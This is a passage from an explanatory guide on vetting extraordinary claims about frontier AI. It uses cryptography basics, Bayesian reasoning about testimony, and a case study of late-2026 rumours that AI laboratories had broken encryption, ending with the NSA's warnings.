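# How to vet extraordinary claims about frontier AI before they shape policy

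## What it means to break a cipher, and what counts as an extraordinary claim

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models of their day. A capability claim is a statement that one of them can do, or has done, a specific thing, such as proving a theorem, writing a computer worm or recovering a secret key. Most such claims matter only to the people who buy or study the models. Some would require a government to act if true, and those can reach a minister before anyone outside the laboratory has seen evidence.

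Suppose an official hears that an AI laboratory can break the encryption banks use. A similar rumour spread in late November 2026, along with warnings about financial data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). Before acting, the official needs to know which cipher the claim concerns and at what key size, what the attack costs to run, whether it needs a machine that nobody has built, and who besides the claimant has checked it. The word "break" leaves all of this open, because cryptographers use it both for attacks a student could carry out today and for attacks that would take billions of years to compute.

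### Public keys and the three problems behind them

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a symmetric cipher, the older kind, the sender and receiver share one secret key. AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the usual choice today. But a bank and a new customer have no shared key. Public-key cryptography solves this problem with a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

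A visit to a bank's website uses all of these. A signature shows that the site belongs to the bank, a public-key exchange gives both sides a fresh shared key, and AES encrypts the traffic under that key. An attacker needs to defeat only one of them. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft from the US standards body NIST, states the general rule that the weakest algorithm and key size determine the strength of the whole.

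The two keys in a pair are mathematically related, so in principle anyone could work out the private key from the public one. The private key is protected because this requires solving a problem for which nobody has published a fast method. Most public-key systems in use rely on one of three such problems.

RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The owner picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is easy, but recovering 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes a little trial and error. In a 2048-bit RSA key the product has 617 digits, and the best published methods on ordinary computers are far too slow to factor it. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key at once.

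Elliptic-curve systems use a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The key's owner takes a fixed public point, picks a secret number *k*, adds together *k* copies of the point and publishes the result. Repeated doubling makes this quick even when *k* has more than seventy digits. Recovering *k* from the published point is called the discrete logarithm problem, and no comparable shortcut for solving it is publicly known. P-256 and Curve25519 are widely used curves.

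The newest family relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key amounts to a long list of linear equations in secret unknowns, with a small error added to each. School algebra would recover the secret if not for the errors, which turn the task into finding the grid point nearest to a given spot. That is very hard in so many dimensions. NIST has standardised two lattice systems, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

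Nobody has proved that any of the three problems is hard. According to an Open University course text, researchers can show only that an algorithm has resisted the attacks they know about, and new mathematics may weaken one that had seemed immune. Therefore, no one can dismiss a claimed break as impossible.

A fast method already exists in theory for two of the three. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, which Shor first presented in 1994, gives procedures for factoring and for discrete logarithms whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits. They need a quantum computer, which computes with quantum states (qubits) instead of ordinary bits. A large, reliable one would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at the key sizes in use. Shor's method does not work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which is why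 NIST chose them as part of post-quantum cryptography, the family of systems meant to resist quantum computers.

No quantum computer is large enough to break a 2048-bit RSA key, but estimates of the size required have fallen. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated 20 million qubits, while *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 of a specialised, error-resistant type. Officials are already worried because some data that an adversary records today would still do damage if decrypted ten years from now, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Signatures carry a different risk. Someone who becomes able to forge them in 2036 can impersonate a bank from then on, but cannot go back and log in as a customer in 2026.

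### Security level, and what people call a break

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by its security level, which is the number of basic operations the best known attack needs, written as a power of two. A 128-bit security level means about 2^128 operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so breaking a system with 128-bit security takes nearly nine trillion times as many operations as breaking one with 85-bit security.

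In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) used Bitcoin mining to put large powers of two in perspective. Miners at that time performed about 2^74 hash computations in the ten minutes it took to produce one block. At that rate, 2^128 operations would take 2^54 blocks. A year holds roughly 2^16 blocks, so the work would take about 2^38 years, or some twenty times the age of the universe. An attack requiring 2^80 operations would take only 2^6 blocks, or just under eleven hours.

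An *academic break* is any attack that takes less work than the security level a cipher was designed for, even if nobody could carry it out. In the standard example, from Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, an attack that takes 2^110 encryptions breaks a cipher that should take 2^128 to search. The Bitcoin miners of 2019 would need more than a million years to run that attack. The best attack on the full 128-bit version of AES is also an academic break. It takes about 2^126 steps and 2^88 samples of text in both plain and encrypted form, and Aumasson estimates that it would take more resources in practice than trying every key.

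A *practical break* is an attack that someone can run against keys in real use. Aumasson proposed labels for the grey area between the two kinds of break. He calls a cipher "attacked" when the best attack beats the cipher's intended security level but remains physically infeasible, "wounded" when the attack takes around 2^100 operations and improvements could soon matter, and "broken" when it takes around 2^80. He thinks only wounded and broken ciphers require action.

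These labels would help the official a good deal, since ordinary usage often doesn't distinguish between them. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, relayed an unconfirmed report that a new algorithm cuts the security of 256-bit elliptic curves from 128 bits to 85. Cryptographers would call that a break, but Cook roughly estimates that the energy for a single attack might still cost $100 million.

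How worrying an academic break is depends on the type of cipher. Cryptographers say that attacks only get better, and Aumasson checked this saying against the record for symmetric ciphers. The best attack on a version of AES reduced to seven rounds of scrambling (the full 128-bit version has ten) went from 2^155 operations in 2000 to 2^146 nearly two decades later, which is still far too many to carry out. He explicitly excludes public-key systems from this reassurance. The security of one family of elliptic curves used in those systems dropped from 128 bits to 59. The official's bank depends on both types of cipher, and a small advance against the public-key part is more worrying than one against the symmetric part.

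Academic breaks also change what engineers build. The designers of SHA-3, a standard for computing short fingerprints of files, raised its number of rounds from 18 to 24 after someone described an attack that takes 2^1024 operations. Aumasson (2025), in *6 years after too much crypto*, calls that attack "pretty dumb" and the extra rounds a waste. In 2019 he had thought the change was probably justified because nobody yet understood what the attack implied.

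Some failures leave the cipher itself intact. In 2012 researchers recovered the private RSA keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness. When two devices pick the same prime, anyone can extract it from their public keys with a quick calculation, without any hard factoring. In 2017 a flaw in Infineon's security chips made 1024-bit and 2048-bit keys on the affected smartcards practical to factor. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a web page that tracks claims of RSA breaks, lists both cases and notes that an AI system good at finding such flaws could break many real keys while the mathematics of RSA stayed sound. The claim "An AI can break RSA keys" might therefore be true only of one manufacturer's product.

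A fourth sort of result, the asymptotic result, describes how the number of operations an attack needs grows as the problem gets larger. It does not break anything in use, though headlines call it a break, and it may not apply to the sizes that people actually use. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a new quantum algorithm for lattice problems of the type behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats older attacks when the lattices grow large enough in a particular way. At the standard sizes, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks need vastly fewer. By the definition above, the algorithm does not qualify even as an academic break of the two standards. The group, a panel of cryptographers, still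 took it seriously because it exploits structure that both standards share and because improvements are likely.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

A claim can be extraordinary because past experience makes it improbable, because it would have large consequences if true, or both. Claims meet only one of these conditions more often than the word "extraordinary" suggests. Another defect in a chip maker's key generation would not surprise specialists, given the flaws found in 2012 and 2017, but it could force a country to replace its identity cards. A proof that ordinary computers can factor in polynomial time would astonish number theorists, but if the polynomial were steep enough, the method would be too slow to threaten the keys banks use. A way to factor 2048-bit keys on ordinary computers with little computation would be both improbable and highly consequential.

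It helps to consider a claim's improbability and its consequences separately. An official has reason to ask for more evidence before believing an improbable claim, but also to start preparing before all the evidence is in if the consequences would be large.

With AI, the standard set by past experience also keeps changing. The Newsroom America digest notes that recent mathematical advances lent the November rumours some credibility: Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, and Google DeepMind's AI agents had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA systems. An official who judged the rumours by how similar ones turned out in 2015 would be too sceptical. But neither achievement provides a fast way to factor large numbers, and an impressive record in one branch of mathematics is only weak evidence about a specific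 result in another.

### Five stages of evidence

Claims about AI and encryption usually start with very little behind them and, sometimes, gather support. Five stages cover most of the route.

| Stage | What exists | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | Second-hand reports, often without a named source | Weigh the people who repeat it |
| Announcement | A named organisation asserts the result and keeps the method back | Weigh its record, its motives and its exact words |
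| Published method | A paper or code that sets out the attack | Look for errors and estimate the cost |
| Independent check | Specialists without a stake have worked through the method | Compare their verdicts and reasons |
| Repeatable demonstration | The attack succeeds on keys or problems that others chose | Verify the answer, or run the attack again |

America 2.0 rates claims on a similar four-level scale. It puts a laboratory's statement and an unchecked published method at the same level, "mixed". That seems too generous to the statement, because any competent outsider can find a mistake in a published method, sometimes within days, but can't refute an announcement that withholds the details.

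A claim's stage depends on the evidence for it, not the danger it describes. Anthropic's lattice algorithm had reached the fourth stage by 30 November 2026 but put nobody's keys at risk. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced, without publishing a method, that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That claim was at the second stage, yet both companies were hurrying to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

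Not every claim moves up the scale in order, either. Someone who posts the two prime factors of a number that others have failed to factor has given a demonstration without publishing a method, since anyone can multiply the primes to check the answer. Secret checks fit the scale badly. When a government agency examines a withheld method and vouches for it, the agency has really checked the method, but the public receives only a second announcement from a better-informed source.

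### Why start with ciphers

Ciphers are a good place to learn how to vet such claims, partly because there have been so many. When NIST invited post-quantum designs, it received 69 submissions that it accepted for the first round, each in effect a claim to be secure. Researchers had attacked eight of them by the end of 2017, some within days, as Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, recount. Verdicts tend to be sharp as well: either the recovered key opens the message or it does not. (The academic end is murkier. Aumasson describes published attacks on a design called Kravatte and admits that it is unclear whether they break it.)

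The field also has people who attack ciphers for a living, and few other areas of AI could assemble a panel of expert reviewers as quickly. Anthropic showed its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November, and two weeks later the Cryptography Incident Review Group, with 21 members from universities and companies, had a public assessment ready.

The comparison with other AI capabilities is weaker in several ways. For example, a claim that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen can't be checked by recovering a key. Nobody should run the decisive experiment, and the answer depends on the novice. It also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, so a failed test may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. A written cipher attack, by contrast, works for anyone who follows the steps. There is also less time to test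 a model. Anthropic and OpenAI observe that people come to trust cryptographic systems that survive repeated attempts to break them. AES has had more than twenty years of such attempts, whereas developers may replace a model within months, and testing then has to begin again.

Even in cryptography, a clear test settles only part of a claim about AI capability. An Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, and anyone can confirm the factors by multiplying them. That check doesn't show what Claude contributed or whether the method was new. According to the Newsroom America digest, Claude's contribution was coordinating computing capacity, and the factoring algorithm was not new.

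## How much evidence an improbable claim needs

People who doubt a reported breakthrough often say that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan famous in 1979, but the idea is much older. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, found a version from 1708, in which Benjamin Bayly wrote, "These matters being very extraordinary, will require a very extraordinary proof". The slogan is right, but an official can't use it to judge how improbable a claim is or when the evidence is good enough.

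### From Hume to Sagan

The argument behind the slogan comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who considered in *Of Miracles* (1748) when to believe a witness who reports something unheard of. He thought people trust testimony only because experience has taught them that it is usually right. Experience also teaches them how the world usually behaves. When a witness reports something that never happens, these two lessons conflict, and the listener should follow the stronger one, but with less confidence than if there had been no conflict. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

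Hume allowed that testimony can sometimes be enough. If authors in every language agreed that the whole earth went dark for eight days in January 1600, and travellers brought the same tradition home from everywhere, he would accept it. But he would not accept that Queen Elizabeth died, lay buried for a month and came back to rule for three more years, even if every historian of England said so. He drew the distinction because the darkness has analogies in nature, whereas the resurrection violates its laws. The testimony for the darkness would also be harder to fake, since a court can stage a death but nobody could have got the chroniclers of every nation to tell the same lie.

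The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), called an event extraordinary when it belongs to a class with very few members. Drawing the only white ball from an urn of a million balls is extraordinary, while drawing number 475,813 from a million numbered balls is just as improbable but ordinary, because nothing sets that number apart. He concluded that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs, because error and deceit become likelier explanations for a report of it as the event becomes less likely.

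Laplace also worked out how much a witness's motive matters. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 numbered balls, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that the highest number was drawn. If he has no reason to favour any number, his report is 90% likely to be right. But if he profits when people believe the highest number was drawn, and half of his false reports therefore name it, his report is less than 2% likely to be right by Laplace's method. A company that attracts investors with news of a breakthrough has a similar motive. It also has a reputation to lose if outsiders catch it in a falsehood, and Hume counted that risk in a witness's favour.

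Sagan used the slogan in *Broca's Brain*, a book that dealt with claims such as levitation and alien visitors. He never defined "extraordinary", so critics can apply the word to anything that departs from majority opinion. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, blames much later misuse of the slogan on the missing definition. His main example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid caused a sudden cooling 12,900 years ago. Its supporters had found glass spherules and extra iridium in sediments of the right age, yet two geologists called it an extraordinary claim and warned that taking such stories seriously would damage science's credibility. Sagan might well have objected to this use of his phrase, since he considered scientists' opposition to new ideas as much of a problem as public gullibility.

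Deming would reserve "extraordinary" for claims that a mass of evidence directly contradicts. The claim that a stone can float in the air is extraordinary because millions of people have seen stones fall. Those observations did not contradict the claim that a machine could fly, so that claim was not extraordinary, even before anyone had built one.

Deming is right that novelty alone should not count against a claim, but his own standard goes too far. He holds that past failures weigh against cold fusion only if the apparatus was identical in all respects, so changing a single parameter makes them irrelevant. By that standard, decades of failed attacks on RSA would not count against any new attack, because each one differs in some way from the old ones. It seems more sensible to give a failure less weight the less it resembles the new attempt. Deming also takes "extraordinary evidence" to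 mean a very large number of observations, so that a million reports of falling lead would need a million and one reports of floating lead to outweigh them. This treats all observations as equally good, but a single multiplication can confirm a factorisation however many people have failed to find it.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule replaces this counting with a measure of how good each piece of evidence is. In its simplest form it uses odds:

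**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

Odds of 1 to 1,000 mean that the claim is 1,000 times as likely to be false as true. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a newspaper with good sources would report a real codebreaking advance 50% of the time and an imaginary one 5% of the time, its report has a likelihood ratio of 10.

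People tend to forget the second of those figures. A story that would spread just as widely if it were false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it should not change anyone's mind. Hume noticed this in country towns, where two young people of equal rank had only to meet twice for the whole neighbourhood to say they were getting married. People enjoyed passing on the news, so its spread was weak evidence that the couple would marry.

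Official silence can also be evidence against a claim. If officials would confirm a real break within a month four times out of five, and would almost never confirm a false one, then a month without confirmation divides the odds that the break is real by about five. Silence is much weaker evidence to an outsider when governments have reason to keep a real break secret.

### When three reports are one report

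Suppose an official puts the odds that a laboratory has broken a major cipher at 1 to 1,000. Three newspapers then report that it has, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,000 and the odds become even. If all three papers repeat one anonymous post, the second and third reports add no evidence, because they would have followed the first whether or not the claim was true. The odds are then 10 to 1,000, a probability of about 1%.

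Most real cases fall in between. If reporters at the later papers each made a phone call or two before repeating the story, we might give each of their reports a ratio of 2. That would bring the odds to 40 to 1,000, or about 4%.

The multiplication requires the reports to be independent, meaning that a mistake by one paper doesn't make a mistake by the others more likely. Different bylines don't guarantee this, because two reporters who have never met may both use the same investor as a source or rely on the same misreading of a technical paper.

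Independent agreement on a detail can be surprisingly strong evidence, as Laplace showed with another urn. This one holds the numbers 1 to 100. One witness tells the truth nine times in ten, the other seven times in ten, and both say that number 2 was drawn. The odds that they are right are 2,079 to 1, because two liars would rarely pick the same wrong number. If the urn held only two numbers, the odds would be 21 to 1, because two liars would have to name the same wrong number. Laplace assumed that the witnesses had no secret agreement. If they had settled on a wrong number beforehand, the odds would drop to 21 to 1 even with a hundred numbers in the urn.

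Two leakers who separately name the same elliptic curve and the same fall in its security level deserve much more weight than two who say only that something big is coming. But the match adds no weight if one of them read the figure in the other's post.

Retelling weakens a story further. Laplace pointed out that when a claim passes along a chain of witnesses and has no probability apart from their testimony, its probability is the product of their reliabilities. After five people who are each right nine times in ten, that probability is about 59%.

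### Why ordinary evidence can be very strong

Ordinary evidence can be enough to establish a very improbable claim, though people who have learned to discount rumours may come to doubt this. Xu's *Strong evidence is common* gives an everyday example. Before a stranger introduces himself, the odds that he is called Mark Xu are at best 1 to 1,000,000. Once he has given that name, most people would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name too. If both figures are right, hearing those two words provided evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 20 million. That is about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

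Several readers thought this was too quick. In the discussion of Xu's post, Marcello Herreshoff supposed that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Even the closest examination of a licence then couldn't make the name more than 99.9% certain. Another commenter observed that a stranger who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, would meet with suspicion, although that name may be no rarer than Xu's. A joker or a liar might well choose a famous name but would hardly ever choose Mark Xu. The strength of evidence therefore depends on the most likely way it could have arisen if the claim were false. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, thought people make errors in both directions, rounding strong evidence down to something that sounds reasonable and adding up many weak pieces while ignoring the correlations between them.

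Xu's title can also mislead. *Weak evidence is common*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that a person can meet strong evidence every day even if most of the evidence around them is weak. Most of what circulates about unreleased AI models is weak evidence.

The factors of a challenge number, one that somebody other than the claimant fixed in advance, are about as strong as evidence gets. Suppose the number is 2,048 bits long and someone posts its two prime factors. A person guessing primes at random would succeed less than once in 10^300 tries. That outweighs almost any prior doubt that the poster has the factors.

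The claim that the poster also has a new way of factoring is separate, and Herreshoff's ceiling applies to it. The person who set the challenge might have leaked the primes or chosen them badly. If the chance of either is 1 in 10,000, the factors have a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 as evidence for a new method. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 then become 10 to 1 in favour. Factoring a second number, set by someone with no connection to the first setter, raises the odds to 100,000 to 1. But if both setters used the same faulty software to pick their primes, as owners of the flawed Infineon smartcards unknowingly did, the second number adds very little evidence.

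### Which past cases to count

All these calculations start from a prior, which usually comes from a base rate: how often similar claims have turned out true. It is hard to decide which claims count as similar. Claims to have broken a major, long-established cipher have usually failed, though that is an impression from well-known cases, and a proper count would include the many claims that nobody bothered to refute. Claims to have broken a new design turn out true much more often, as the early attacks on NIST's post-quantum candidates showed. An official who used one base rate for both groups would be too ready to believe a claimed break of RSA and too sceptical of a claimed break of a signature scheme published last year.

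AI makes the choice of base rate harder. One argument for keeping the old rate for established ciphers is that the ciphers have not changed. People with strong incentives to factor large numbers have worked on the problem for decades, and if no fast method exists, even the most capable AI will not find one. A year of astonishing results also encourages false claims. If true claims double while false ones rise tenfold, a claim picked at random is less likely to be true than before.

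The case against relying on the old base rate goes back to Hume, who told of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned soundly, since nothing in his experience resembled frost, but the prince was wrong. Hume noted in a footnote that people in Sumatra had always seen liquid water in their own climate but had never seen water in Russia in winter, so they could not be sure what it would do there. Similarly, the long record of failed attempts to break RSA mostly shows what unaided people could do. In 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had long thought out of reach, so it is hard to say how well the older record predicts what such systems will find.

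*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) offers the best evidence that old expectations have misled people. In October, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitics, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

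In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Those are seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He says many of his earlier forecasts were too low because he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he averaged it with the older, slower trend.

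Other forecasters did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey respondent predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That is a concern for anyone relying on forecasts about computer security, although hacking exercises test very different skills from finding a new way to factor numbers. Todd also found that he and most others had been right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters' errors were mainly about what AI could do, and much less about how soon it would change the economy.

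The claim that an AI has found a practical way to factor 2048-bit numbers on ordinary computers is true only if such a method exists and an AI has already found it. Todd's scoring bears almost entirely on the second condition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a practical method exists. If the chance that AI would have found it by now rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the prior rises a hundredfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, but the claim is still very probably false. Even if AI were certain to find any method that exists, the prior could not exceed 5%.

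A good forecasting record for company leaders doesn't transfer directly either. They were predicting a trend that their own engineers helped produce, and a forecast of a benchmark score can be nearly right, whereas a claim that a company has broken RSA is either true or false. The company's record still matters, but an official who has already raised the prior because the claimant is a leading laboratory should not also treat the laboratory's prestige as fresh evidence.

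The lower prior in the table is the official's starting point in the earlier example. The higher is roughly the 5% ceiling, which would apply if AI were certain to have found any method that exists. The percentages give the probability that the claim is true.

| Evidence | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three reports that repeat one source | 1% | 33% |
| Three independent reports | 50% | 98% |
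| One challenge number factored | 91% | 99.8% |
| Two factored, from unconnected setters | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The choice of reference class matters a great deal while there are only rumours, but hardly at all once two challenge numbers have been factored. No calculation will settle which class is right. But switching from one prior to the other changes the odds fiftyfold, while learning that three reports are independent changes them a hundredfold, so an official with limited time would do better to find out where the reports came from.

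## Rumours and official warnings: the encryption scare of November and December 2026

In late 2026 the public heard, mostly from people who had seen none of the work, that AI laboratories could break widely used encryption. The reports mixed up three things, and people often took evidence for one as evidence for another. The first was a rumour that a laboratory could break 2048-bit RSA, which appears to have been false. The second was a set of Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography, which were real but harmless in practice. The third was a weakness in some other cipher, which governments confirmed but would not identify.

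### Hearsay in November

The rumour began in October, according to America 2.0, when people on X speculated about what the laboratories' new mathematical results might mean for encryption. From 15 November, anonymous users claimed that a laboratory had broken it. They named no source and offered no factored number as evidence, but news from the laboratories made the claims easy to believe. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a question about the limits of algebraic computation that theorists had cared about since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

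Some of the people who spread the rumour may have had real information. Anthropic showed its lattice results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and also gave drafts to the US government. By the last week of the month, a fair number of people knew something was coming. But the anonymous posts started a day before the cryptographers saw the results, so the cryptographers probably didn't start the rumour.

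Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was the first well-known expert to support the story. On his blog on 25 November, he forecast that some new algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". He separately reported being "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources", that the laboratories were "sitting on one or more bombshells in that area". He had not seen the work and felt "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were. Many readers combined the two claims and concluded that a laboratory had already broken encryption in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from this misreading.

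Two days later Aaronson narrowed his claim. He wrote that he had "specific information" about one result, a theoretical breakthrough that the laboratories would soon release. He said it "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". He had no specific information about the more dangerous breaks that others were describing.

The press could not confirm any of the rumours, as *Nature* acknowledged on 26 November. Two days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline about revelations that could cause "global chaos", but reported in the article below it that no AI company had announced anything about encryption.

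Then Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with both laboratories, replied to a post claiming that one of them might have cracked RSA-2048. He had "heard this from a few people", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026). He did not say who they were or how they knew. On 30 November Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told Reuters that its cryptographers were reviewing the matter "intensively" and that it would offer no assessment until they had finished. The BSI would probably have looked into any claim this prominent, true or false, so news of the review had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and did little to corroborate the claim.

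### The lattice papers

On the morning of 30 November people guessed the title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper from a coded fingerprint that someone briefed on it had posted. Around noon Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the paper described the breakthrough he had been hinting at. He thought it was a huge development but not an imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, would be impractically slow even on one, and affects ciphers that engineers generally don't rely on alone. He still couldn't dismiss the rumours of something worse or trace their source. Anthropic released the papers that evening, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group agreed that the attack was far from practical.

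By then the *Financial Times* had called Aaronson's post "very annoying", and hundreds of people on social media had accused him of irresponsible rumour-mongering or worse. One of them, an investor in a quantum computing company, demanded that the university fire him for suggesting that ordinary computers could ever threaten cryptography. Aaronson replied that commenters had asked him directly and that he had refused to lie.

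A fairer criticism than most he received is that he announced a bombshell without being able to say what it was, and could have foreseen that readers would imagine the worst. His posts were still good testimony, because he signed them, distinguished what he knew from what he had heard, and within two days corrected the impression he had given. His clearest overstatement came on 30 November, when he wrote that some of the main post-quantum systems were not really post-quantum at all. That is defensible as a remark about how the computation needed for the attack grows, but Anthropic, the review group and NIST all continued to back the standards at the sizes people use.

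The sceptics felt vindicated. On 1 December Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, condemned "irresponsible rumor mongering" and observed that nobody has used a quantum computer to factor a number larger than 15. Bode (2026), in *Quantum Computing Encryption Circle Jerk*, dismissed the affair as another AI hype cycle that had come to nothing. They were right that the lattice papers endangered nobody, and right to doubt a general collapse. But both wrote as if nothing more would follow, and the US government contradicted them on 2 December.

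Their mistake is easy to understand. Once a harmless result turns up that could explain the rumours, no other explanation seems necessary. Suppose the laboratories had a 20% chance of holding a harmless theoretical result and, independently, a 5% chance of holding a dangerous one, and that rumours would follow 80% of the time if they held either or both and 10% of the time if they held neither. Hearing the rumours raises the probability of a dangerous result from 5% to about 15%. Learning that the harmless result exists brings it back down to 5%, because the rumours are then equally likely with or without a dangerous one.

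It does not bring the probability to zero, and 5% is probably too low. Anthropic had just shown that it was using unreleased models to look for attacks on ciphers, and a laboratory that looks hard enough to find one result is more likely than others to have found a second.

### The warnings of 2 December

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, issued its warning on 2 December. It told the operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It also confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement with CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

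This was the first confirmation from named bodies in contact with the discoverers. The bodies did not say which ciphers the discoveries affected or what an attack would cost. Such a warning still deserves serious attention because the NSA seldom gives one. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called it "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). The advice surprised Schneier (2026), who noted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. An agency would need a good reason to hurry its most sensitive users onto them.

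That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call. Their signatures made industry action more likely but added little evidence about the discoveries. Most of the companies had not claimed to find anything, and they may all have relied on what the government or the two laboratories told them.

On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The announcement had no bearing on the undisclosed weakness, but it cleared up a potentially harmful confusion. Anyone who thought the NSA was reacting to the lattice papers might have concluded that it was sending people towards the ciphers that Anthropic had weakened.

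The story was also exaggerated as it spread. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quoted the NSA correctly, but the quote doesn't support the headline, because even an academic break would "impact the security" of a cipher.

### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

The NSA's press release and the joint statement came out on the same day and seemed to conflict. In the press release, the NSA wrote that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The three agencies' current assessment in the joint statement was that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption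 Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

They are logically compatible. The agencies denied only that the threat is both immediate and widespread, and an attack that a few rich governments could run today would be immediate without being widespread. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic software engineer, suggested this reading within hours in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). He wrote that the attack might be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford to run it. An attack that cost $100 million in energy per key, as Cook roughly estimated from an unconfirmed report, would fit the agencies' statement, but so would an attack that nobody can run until someone improves it.

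The two texts also had different readers. The NSA was writing for people who keep secrets for a very long time. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't much mind who can read his Amazon orders by then. A threat to such secrets can be significant before anyone can carry out the attack, because adversaries can record messages now and decrypt them later. The joint statement seems to have been for the general public, and its main purpose was to prevent panic.

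The NSA also attributed the significant threat to the discoveries combined with quantum computing, while the joint assessment covered only the AI advances, so the agencies could hold both views without contradiction. They evidently thought that defenders should start work at once and did not expect a wave of attacks in the meantime. Neither text includes an estimate of what one attack costs and how quickly that cost might fall, which a bank would need to decide how fast to move.

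### What outsiders read in the guidance

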